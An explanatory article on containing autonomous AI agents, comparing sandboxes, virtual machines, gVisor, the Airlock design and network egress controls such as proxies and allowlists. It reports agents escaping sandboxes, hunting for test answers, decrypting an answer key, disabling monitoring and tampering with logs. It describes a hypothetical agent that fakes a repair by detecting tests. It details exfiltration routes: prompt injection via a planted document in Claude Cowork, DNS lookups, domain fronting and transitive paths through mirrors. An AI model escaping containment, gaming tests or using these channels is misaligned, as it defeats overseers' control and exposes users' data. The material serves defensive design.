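# Containing autonomous AI agents: isolating the network versus isolating the reasoning

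## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, handle office work and run research, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step. Containing an agent means restricting what it can affect, so that a bad choice does limited damage.

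Developers try to contain AI agents in two ways. Environmental isolation places limits outside the model, on the files, machines and networks the agent can reach. Reasoning-level constraints shape what the agent knows, what it believes about its situation, what it stands to gain, and how training disposes it to act (its "policy", in the technical sense).

According to Anthropic's May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have flatly refused a year earlier to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, but that level of access is now routine there. Better training and safeguards have made failures rarer, but the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, keeps growing.

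### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds a program's login code, and the tests check whether that code works. The session takes four turns. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests to read auth.ts and the test file. On the third turn, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it writes a short message to the developer without requesting a tool, which ends the loop.

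The model only produces text, some of which requests the use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that reads the request, runs the tool, and adds the output to the text the model receives next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The environment is whatever the tools act on, here the developer's computer and everything connected to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run any command that its user could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Repairing a login file requires almost none of that access.

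Developers can limit an agent at nearly every point in its loop. They can restrict what the model reads before the first turn, and training has already shaped what it tends to request. The harness can check each tool request against access rules and reject it, in which case the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic's documentation, typically tries a different approach. The harness can also cap the number of turns or the money spent; a cap of two turns would have stopped this session before the edit. Beneath the harness, a sandbox (a restricted computing environment where the agent's code runs) can hide the rest of the disk and block egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox.

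Even for this small job, it matters whether a restriction is a check in the harness or a limit in the sandbox. The test command runs whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has just written, yet it looks harmless enough that a developer may well approve it permanently. A rule based on the command's name does very little to restrict the code it runs, but the sandbox still limits what any process inside it can touch.

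### A bound that does not depend on the agent

Containment in the strict sense is a bound on an agent's effects that should hold even if the agent is mistaken, manipulated or badly motivated. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wanted a container for testing systems whose motives and abilities were still unknown. They pointed out that the tests researchers run to find out whether a system is safe may themselves be unsafe. The container had to keep the system in and also prevent it from tampering with logs and debuggers, so that researchers could see the computation that actually took place.

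A decade later, Moon and Varshney (2026) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Containment Verification*. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost. Their method treats the model as a black box that may emit any action the harness can represent. A proof checker must then confirm that the harness allows only the effects the access rules permit, whatever actions the model emits and in whatever order. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behavior, so a more capable or worse-intentioned model doesn't weaken it. The model is therefore not part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The access rules and the proof checker are part of it, so a badly written rule still does harm.

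All of this depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the assumption that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the interface they checked. Real products often don't meet it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and that tools added from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in IronClaw, an agent that runs tools inside a controlled runtime when it calls them directly but not when the call goes through an external tool server. The paper concludes that sandboxing "is only effective if all relevant effects are mediated".

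### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by what sets the harm in motion: the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. The developer with the broken login code might tell the agent to bypass a check that slows the work down, or to run a destructive command the developer doesn't understand.

Model misbehaviour is harm a model causes that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. The company describes the sandbox escapes as attempts to be helpful, which suggests that even models that aren't hostile need containment. It also doubts that progress in training alone will reduce this risk. More capable models make fewer plain errors, but they are better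 at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Outsiders can attack the software around the model, as they could any other program. They can also use prompt injection, placing text in something the agent will read, such as a project's README file, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's.

In practice the categories overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker had written the instruction but a legitimate user delivered it, so defences that look for departures from the user's intent had nothing to detect. Credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be sent out of it, whoever is at fault. This is a good practical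 argument for limits outside the model, because one limit can cover all three sources of harm, while a model that has learned not to follow instructions in a README may still follow them in a prompt that its user pastes in.

### From confinement to boxing

People wanted to run programs without having to trust them long before there were AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service owned by somebody else and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data back to its owner. Rules about who may read which file are not enough. The service could write the data into a file that its owner collects later, or encode it in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program can decode the message by measuring the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind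 of path a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information.

His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He dismissed it as impractical because even an innocuous request to the operating system can leak information. His workable version lets a confined program call others if those are also confined or the customer trusts them. The operating system must be trusted, and it must find every channel that could leak information. It must then either let the customer determine what goes into each channel or, with less overhead, limit how much information the channel can carry.

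Two of Lampson's remarks apply to agents almost unchanged. He observed that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself, so it can apply to code that nobody understands. He also observed that confinement does nothing about a service that performs its job badly, and he saw no general technical remedy for that short of certifying the program. The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the customer wants, because Lampson's service only had to return an answer, whereas people use a coding agent to change things.

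*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) recast the question as the "AI confinement problem", with a superintelligent system in place of the untrusted service. The more popular name is AI boxing, which *AI Boxing (Containment)* (Bloom and Multicore) defines as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human contact. The human contact is a weakness Lampson did not have to consider, since the AI might persuade that person to release it. A few people have tested this in role-play.

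A theorem also seems to show that containment is impossible. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) suppose that some checker could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people. They construct a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then does something harmful, so it does harm if and only if the computation finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given computation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do that, so no such checker exists.

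The proof is sound, but it concerns a container that must stop a program whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. It doesn't apply to cruder containers. A machine with no network connection, for example, blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones, so nobody has to predict which are harmful. Moon and Varshney's result is possible for much the same reason, since they prove something about the harness, a modest piece of conventional software, and nothing about the model itself. A crude bound makes the agent less useful, though, because it forbids many harmless actions.

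### Options and motives

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, through boxing, "stunting" (weaker hardware or less information), tripwires that shut the system down if it crosses a set limit, and incentives to cooperate. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals. Its designers might specify principles directly, train it to accept a modest role, give it a procedure for finding better principles, or start with a mind that already has decent motives and make it more capable.

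Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, draws a similar line between option control and motivation control. The distinction rests on an earlier essay of his, which says that an AI goes rogue, meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best well-behaved one. A company worried that an employee might hack its payment system can make the theft likely to fail, which is option control, or hire people who would hate to steal, which is motivation control. Societies likewise make crime difficult and teach children that it's wrong. Carlsmith thinks that writing on AI alignment has focused too much on AIs that would be safe with any amount of power and on controls that would hold against any motive, when most real cases mix the two approaches.

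Bostrom and Carlsmith draw a slightly different line from the one between isolating an agent's environment and constraining its reasoning. Carlsmith treats an AI's options as the product of its environment and its capabilities, so he counts removing dangerous knowledge from a model as option control, alongside locking down its network. He also counts rewarding cooperation as option control. For containment, a more useful test is whether a limit still works when the agent reasons in ways its designers did not expect.

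| Method | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Does it depend on how the agent reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off files, machines or networks | Capability control | Option control | No |
| Automatic shutdown at a tripwire | Capability control | Option control | In part: an agent that knows of the wire may avoid it |
| Withholding or removing knowledge | Capability control | Option control | Yes: the agent may work out what is missing |
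| Making cooperation pay | Capability control | Option control | Yes: the agent has to want the reward and believe in it |
| Training goals and habits | Motivation selection | Motivation control | Yes |

Environmental isolation is meant to limit what an agent can do. If the sandbox has no route to the payroll database, the agent cannot reach it, whether it has misunderstood its task, followed a planted instruction or acted on a bad motive. This holds only as long as the boundary does, and a clever enough agent could find flaws its builders missed. Bostrom concluded that a boxed superintelligence would escape eventually: "sooner or later, it will out". Carlsmith is more hopeful about systems below that level, and expects option control to be most useful for them.

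Even a perfect boundary doesn't control what happens inside it. The coding agent could make the three tests pass by writing login code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers, while real users still can't log in. It would have edited only a file it was allowed to edit. Moon and Varshney therefore leave truthfulness and deception out of their guarantee.

Reasoning-level constraints are meant to change what the agent tends to do, including whether it fakes a repair or attempts an escape. Even if they make bad behavior less likely, they don't rule it out. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time with a hundred attempts that adapted to its responses. This approach makes the model part of the trusted computing base,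 and nobody can yet verify a model the way Moon and Varshney verified a harness.

The two approaches also overlap. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes the sandbox as a "cognitive boundary" as well as a security boundary, because it changes what the model has to reason about. In Codex, for example, the harness gives the model a message before the user's request that describes the sandbox's file permissions and network access and explains when to ask for more. The agent that sets out to fix auth.ts has therefore already read about its limits and can plan with them in mind.

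## Isolating the machine the agent runs on

Suppose the login project relies on a malicious software package. When the coding agent runs the tests, the package tries to open the developer's private SSH key, a file that would let an outsider log in to other machines as the developer. To read the file, the package has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the disk, memory and network. On an unprotected computer, the kernel only checks whether the developer's account has permission to read the key. The account does, so the kernel gives the package the file.

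### Rules inside a shared kernel

The lightest protection is a second check by the kernel. Before the test command starts, the harness gives the kernel rules for file and network access, and the kernel applies them to the command and every program it launches. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap and Landlock do it on Linux.

Whether the package can steal the key then depends on the sandbox's rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands read the whole computer, apart from certain denied directories, but write only inside the project folder. Unless the key is in a denied directory, the package can read it, and only the sandbox's network restrictions keep the package from sending it out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, explains that a sandbox needs file limits as well as network limits, because without file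 limits a hijacked agent could escape and regain network access.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox of this type that starts in about 6 milliseconds. Its trusted computing base includes the host's kernel, the sandbox's supervisor program and the software that runs the agent. The paper puts kernel vulnerabilities out of scope, which is a large exclusion because the confined program still sends its requests to the full host kernel. The documentation for gVisor, an open-source alternative, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". An agent that exploited a kernel flaw could take control of the whole computer and get the key.

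The kernel gives a container its own view of the file system, so the request for the key fails unless somebody has made the developer's home folder available inside. The same kernel still enforces the separation, though, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. The program that sets up the container also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives the example of a since-patched flaw in runc, a widely used container runtime, that let a specially built container reach the host's files.

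### A separate kernel for the agent

gVisor reduces the agent's contact with the host kernel by putting a second kernel in between. This second kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host and answers the container's system calls itself. As gVisor (2019) explains, the Sentry can't even open a file. A helper process opens permitted files for it, and that helper has no access to the host's network. By gVisor's account, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice.

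In a virtual machine, the package's request goes to a complete guest kernel that serves only the agent. The guest has its own virtual disk, which doesn't contain the key. A hypervisor on the host, with help from the processor, confines the guest to its own memory. An agent that takes over the guest kernel gains access to everything inside the virtual machine, including any folders the user has shared with it, but it still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The trusted computing base is therefore the hypervisor, the virtual devices it offers the guest and the host software behind them, since a flaw in any of these could give the agent control of the host.

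A "microVM" keeps this separation but strips down the guest kernel and the virtual devices, and it can start quickly. Wang and Zheng report that the microVM system Firecracker starts in about 100 milliseconds, compared with 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container that runs without administrator rights. However, in 2026 tests by the security company Trail of Bits, an off-the-shelf virtual machine was not enough to contain a cyber-capable agent (Schneier, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, 2026).

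The processor and a small layer of firmware give a confidential virtual machine extra protection, but much of it protects the guest from the host rather than containing the guest. It keeps the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading or altering the guest's memory. *AgenTEE* (2026), for example, uses confidential virtual machines to hide proprietary models and agent code from the device that runs them. The package still won't find the key on the guest's disk. But host software normally still serves that disk and the network connection, so it remains in the trusted computing base alongside the processor and firmware. If the host software fails, the agent may gain control of the host, much as it could from an ordinary virtual machine. If the firmware fails, the guest and host lose their memory protection from each other.

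Nobody has good measurements of how these boundaries compare in strength. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. People usually rank the boundaries by design instead, arguing that the less host code an agent can reach, the fewer flaws it can exploit. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts this argument for ranking microVMs above containers but leaves open how either compares with Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the attack.

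### Keeping the enforcer out of reach

A limit is worth little if the agent can rewrite it. Security engineers have long wanted every access to pass through an enforcer that the confined program can't tamper with and that is small enough for people to analyse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found a basic violation of this requirement in all four agents it examined, which ran file access control at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who hijacked that code could also interfere with the file checks.

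Separate processes don't entirely solve the problem. If a supervisor checks the address a program wants to contact and then lets the original request go ahead, the program may be able to change the address after the check. Sandlock's supervisor instead copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself.

Credentials also need to be kept away from the agent. *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes how Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept the harness, the session log and the agent's workspace in a single container. Code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the access tokens, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its environment to expose them. An attacker with those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly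 capable model couldn't do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the tokens out of the agent's reach, and a proxy outside the sandbox now fetches credentials from a vault and makes external calls on the agent's behalf.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of its main agent products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The agent can't reach the user's computer, so the container mainly serves to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers' data apart. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's own files.

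Claude Code needs those files. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. The company then added an operating-system sandbox in which Claude can write inside the workspace without asking, with network access off by default. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Neither percentage measures how many harmful commands got through, but the high approval rate is a reason not to rely on approval alone, because a person who approves almost every prompt may not be checking them carefully.

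The sandbox has gaps that a user might not expect. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which returns the decision to the user who was approving nearly everything. Settings can disable both the option to run commands when the sandbox can't start and the option to rerun failed commands outside it.

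A sandbox also has to be in place early enough. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's own files before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before acting on those files.

Many developers don't sandbox their agents. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a Zurich startup community and a Georgia Tech course, so the figure is only a rough indication.

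Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Its typical user can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on the user's approval. The virtual machine, or guest, can reach only the folders the user has shared, and the user can make them read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The main credentials stay on the host. Of the six main isolation mechanisms, two operate outside the guest kernel and should keep working even if the agent gains full control of the guest. Checking access to shared folders is still delicate because a link inside one can point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to work out where the link leads before approving the path.

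### Where to run the reasoning loop

Cowork's first version put the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine. Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user and, according to Anthropic, was unaware that it was in a sandbox. More importantly for containment, no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code has such a process, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get it to run a command without the sandbox.

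In the sealed design, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It judged the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach.

That seems right for the malicious package, which runs inside the virtual machine in either design. It is less clear for flaws in the harness, which now processes the model's output on the user's computer. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some have to work with other programs on the host. Cowork treats these servers as ordinary software that the user or an administrator has chosen to trust, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they do.

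Anthropic's hosted service gained more from the same move, because its harness had been sharing a container with untrusted code. The harness now treats the container as a tool. If a container fails, Claude receives an error message and can request another container. The session log is stored separately, so if the harness crashes, a new one can resume the session. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they may never use, and the median wait for the first piece of output fell by about 60%.

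On balance, running the loop outside is the better choice when the harness holds the access rules or the logs, because the agent's code then can't alter them. But this makes the harness part of the trusted computing base, and the harness is usually much newer and less tested than the hypervisor. Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution, because its standard isolation tools held up while the parts it built itself failed.

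### What security teams lose sight of

Companies often install endpoint detection software, which watches a computer's programs for signs of an attack. It can't look inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single opaque process. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. gVisor has a similar effect, since its sandboxed processes don't appear in the host's process list, and gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that inspecting the sandbox's network requires entering the sandbox. (gVisor does offer a monitoring feature that can help detect intrusions.)

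Isolation may force a security team to choose between a boundary that keeps the agent away from the host and software that would show what the agent is doing. Logs collected inside the guest help only while the guest is uncompromised, because an agent that controls the guest kernel could falsify them.

### Airlock

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) from Imperial College London and Microsoft propose a design for containing AI agents. They cite reports of agents that escaped their sandboxes, disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. They assume that the agent may take over its own kernel, and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may help it.

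Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, one for the agent and its tools and another for the enforcer. The hardware and firmware isolate them from each other and from the host, except for one area of memory that only the two machines share. When the package tries to read the SSH key, the agent's kernel has no disk of its own, so it passes the request through the shared memory to a file server in the enforcer's machine. The server finds the file at that path, without following links out of the folder it serves, and checks the access rules before it returns anything. Network requests also go through the enforcer, which holds the real credentials and gives the agent fake ones.

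As long as the enforcer's machine isn't compromised, the access rules apply to every file and network request, even after the agent has taken over its own machine. The agent can't read the stored credentials directly or alter the log. If it reaches the network by another route, it won't have the user's credentials. Airlock also copies its records to an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes, and it delays each new encrypted web connection until the ledger holds the record. If an attacker later takes over the enforcer, the earlier records survive, except perhaps for the last few seconds of file accesses and some other traffic.

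Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with the same agent software in a single confidential virtual machine, running 12 tasks six times in each setup. Average completion time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local computing time rose by 33%, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The outside ledger added another 4%. Bulk data transfer between the agent and the enforcer slowed the most, with throughput 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in one machine. File operations took at most 14% longer, except when a program forced each write onto the disk, which took about 2.5 times as long. No commercial processor yet supported the Arm technology that Airlock needs, so these figures come from a development board that imitates it in software. The researchers expect real hardware to be faster.

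The experiments tested only function and speed, so the case for Airlock's security still depends on its design. The trusted computing base includes the processor, the firmware and everything in the enforcer's machine, which runs a full Linux kernel. That is a lot of code, although the agent can reach it only through two virtual devices, one for files and one for network connections. Some covert channels remain, and the guarantees exclude physical attacks, hardware flaws, denial of service and misuse of services that the rules allow. For example, if the developer permits uploads to a code-hosting site, Airlock will log the connection but isn't guaranteed to stop the agent from publishing the company's source code there.

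## Controlling what the agent can reach over the network

A malicious package that has read the developer's SSH key still has to send it somewhere, but it can do so without breaking out of the sandbox if it can open a connection to its author's server. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, warns that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, but the point applies to all the machine boundaries, from Seatbelt to a full virtual machine.

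There is little academic work on egress control. Rashidi's review lists only one of its 39 papers under this heading, so most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products and from outsiders who found security flaws in them.

### One request, step by step

Under a refuse-by-default rule, the sandbox can contact only destinations on an allowlist. Suppose the login project needs a newer version of a package. The coding agent runs an install command, which has to fetch a file from a package registry, a public site that distributes software.

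In the strictest arrangement, the sandbox has no network connection of its own. Its only way out is a local channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment notes that some programs ignore their proxy settings and try to connect directly. Those attempts fail if the sandbox has no network connection. Vercel's host machine instead redirects outgoing connections to its firewall, whether or not the program follows such settings.

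The command has the registry's name but needs its numerical address, which it would normally get from a name server. That lookup sends a message to the outside world. If code in the sandbox can look up any name, it can write data into the name, and whoever runs the server responsible for that name will receive the data. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that a code-execution service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still allowed public lookups in a mode that AWS had advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". AWS had closed this route by late April 2026, and its documentation now describes the mode as having "limited external network access". *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover. To prevent this, Vercel applies the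 same allowlist to lookups as to connections. A proxy can also check the name and then do the lookup itself.

The proxy then checks the destination by comparing the registry's name with the allowlist. It should also check the IP address, because a domain's owner can point the domain at a machine inside the company's private network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's network proxy refuses private addresses even when the name is on the allowlist. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because the address could change between the check and the connection.

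Most web traffic is encrypted, which limits what the proxy can check. The proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic and, according to Anthropic, relies on the hostname the program gives when it asks for a connection. Code in the sandbox may be able to give an approved name and still reach a different site that shares the same hosting provider, a technique called domain fronting. A stricter proxy decrypts each request, examines it and encrypts it again before sending it on, which works only if the sandbox trusts certificates issued by the proxy. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on the training of an AI model, describes using a proxy of this kind for tasks that needed the network. Its rules could allow or refuse particular pages on a site and particular types of request. Such a proxy handles the decrypted contents of the traffic, including any secrets, so more of the containment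 depends on it.

A proxy also has to block traffic when it fails. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug, since patched, in the open-source sandbox that Anthropic built for Claude Code. If the user had approved no domains, the software didn't properly enforce the network limits, so the strictest setting could have given the weakest protection. Bugs like this are easy to miss because the agent's ordinary work continues as before. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, ran probes before each agent started to check for such problems. Some probes confirmed that forbidden operations failed, others attempted bypasses, and a third group confirmed that permitted operations still worked. In October 2026, Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* reported that the security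 startup AIR had found a filtering flaw in Vercel's sandbox that could let an agent send data outside its approved network.

If the registry is private, the request also needs a credential. With Docker's sandboxes, the agent holds only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key as the request goes out. A malicious package that searched the sandbox would find the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. Anthropic also adopted this separation for its hosted agents. It hides the credential but doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do with it, since the proxy will attach the real key to any request that fits its rules. The rules therefore need to be narrow. Vercel's firewall can restrict a credential to one page and one type of request, so code could submit results to a service but not read anything else there. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic routes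 all exchanges with the code-hosting site GitHub through a proxy. Before attaching the real token, the proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the branch (a separate line of work within a project) set for the session.

The proxy logs the request outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit the log. *Avalon-M1* also describes an audit mode in which the proxy allows all requests but records those it would have refused, which is useful for finding out what a new allowlist would break. If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, the log shows which site the agent contacted but little about what it sent. Even a full log can mislead. Anthropic points out that when planted text has caused an agent to leak data, the log may show only "a successful, authorized API call".

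The reply then travels back through the proxy. It may be a redirect, which sends the program to another address, and the proxy has to check that address as it would a new request. The reply may also contain planted instructions, even if it comes from a trusted service, because strangers write much of the content these services host. In Claude Code and Cowork, a proxy can pass a tool's reply to a small, fast model that checks for such instructions before the main model reads it. Anthropic accepts that this check adds delay and will miss some attacks.

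### No network, a short list, or everything

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three settings for Codex's cloud service: no internet, an allowlist, or unrestricted access.

| Setting | Work it permits | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Editing and testing with files and packages already in the sandbox | Files in the workspace, plus anything the agent can reach through tools that run elsewhere |
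| Short allowlist | Installing packages, calling a few services, submitting code | Any data the agent can read, through any function at a listed address; planted text from those addresses |
| Open access | Research on the live web, work with unfamiliar sites and services | The same data, to any destination; planted text from anywhere; other people's systems, which the agent could attack |

Repairing auth.ts shouldn't need a network once the project's packages are in place. Codex's cloud service disconnects the agent by default. A setup script first downloads what the project needs, with full internet access. The service then removes any stored secrets, disconnects the sandbox and hands control to the agent. An agent that started a moment early would have both the secrets and the network. In *Avalon-M1*, the agent's first command waits until the proxy confirms that any new rules are in force.

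An agent with "no network" usually still needs some network access, because its model runs on a company's servers and the harness has to reach it. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox must allow at least one approved destination. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on company servers, separates the agent loop from the sandbox that runs the agent's code. The machine running the loop can reach a name server, one model service and a gateway to the agent's tools, while the sandbox typically gets no outside access. Tools can also have their own connections. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass Cowork's egress controls entirely. By default, Codex's web search uses results OpenAI has already collected instead of fetching live pages, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

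An allowlist works well against the simplest attack, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to send data to the attacker's server. In the experiments of *Silent Egress* (2026), the agent attempted the leak every time, and an allowlist of four domains blocked every attempt. Warnings in the prompt did much worse, with more than half of the attacks succeeding even when two warnings were combined. These results are strong evidence for enforcing the limit outside the model, but the test was easy for the allowlist because the attacker's domain was not on it.

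Real allowlists are rarely that short. *Permission Denied* used a fixed list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. OpenAI's preset for common software dependencies has about 70, including github.com, google.com, azure.com and microsoft.com. Developers want long lists because a coding agent that can't fetch a package often can't finish its job, and nobody knows in advance which one it will need. Many of the listed sites let anybody open an account and receive data. OpenAI lets users restrict the agent to types of request meant for reading, which makes a long list safer by blocking ordinary uploads. But a request to read a page includes the page's address, which can carry data out just as a name lookup can.

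Open network access permits the widest range of work, and for some research tasks it may be the only practical choice. Protection then depends almost entirely on the model's judgement and any remaining limits on files and credentials. Users can also enable open access by accident. When Codex runs on a developer's own machine, one setting turns on network access for commands and another restricts the destinations, so a developer who uses only the first gets unrestricted outbound access.

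### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates an attack on it. In the demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property records and uploaded a document from elsewhere. The document contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload one of the user's files, a loan estimate, to that account, and Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

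The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a different scenario, a version of the attack also succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting prompt injection. PromptArmor also reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in the claude.ai chat service before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

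The virtual machine's isolation did not fail. Claude read only files the user had shared, and the proxy checked the upload's destination as designed. The destination was api.anthropic.com, the address programs use to access Anthropic's models. Cowork can't function without that address, so it was on the allowlist, and the proxy let the files through.

After this case, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that address. The company had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It had meant to let Cowork call the model, but the same entry also let any code in the virtual machine upload files to any Anthropic account for which the code had a key.

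Other familiar addresses have the same problem. PromptArmor warns about allowlist entries that cover a cloud provider's whole domain, which a developer might add to reach one storage area. Any customer of the provider, including an attacker, can rent space under that domain. Docker's documentation makes a similar point about github.com, where approval covers everything that users have put on the site. A good test of a proposed entry is therefore what a stranger with an account at that address could receive from the agent. This is much more useful to know than whether the organization running the site is trustworthy, since nobody doubted that Anthropic was trustworthy in the Cowork case.

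To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy allows only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for that session, and rejects any other key, including one planted by an attacker. It also blocks certain request headers that could have made Anthropic's servers fetch material from another address for the agent.

Anthropic's servers couldn't easily have made this check, because a request from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same as a legitimate request the attacker sends from home. The request's origin is clear only inside the virtual machine. But a check there presumably protects less against an agent that has taken over the virtual machine's kernel than against one fooled by planted text. The fix also covers only one address. Each of the other entries on an allowlist would need its own rule about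 whose account the agent may use, and most outside services don't issue tokens tied to somebody else's sandbox.

### Services that several agents share

A company that doesn't want agents to contact public registries can run a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of the packages. The allowlist then needs one entry for the mirror instead of one for each registry. For ordinary software, this is probably a much tighter limit.

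But the mirror usually has internet access so that it can get new packages. If an agent can make the mirror fetch an address the agent chooses, it regains the access that the sandbox took away. Web caches that retrieve live pages and name servers that forward lookups to the outside carry the same risk. OpenAI calls such routes "transitive paths". Even flawless sandbox rules may not close them, because the forbidden connection starts at a different machine.

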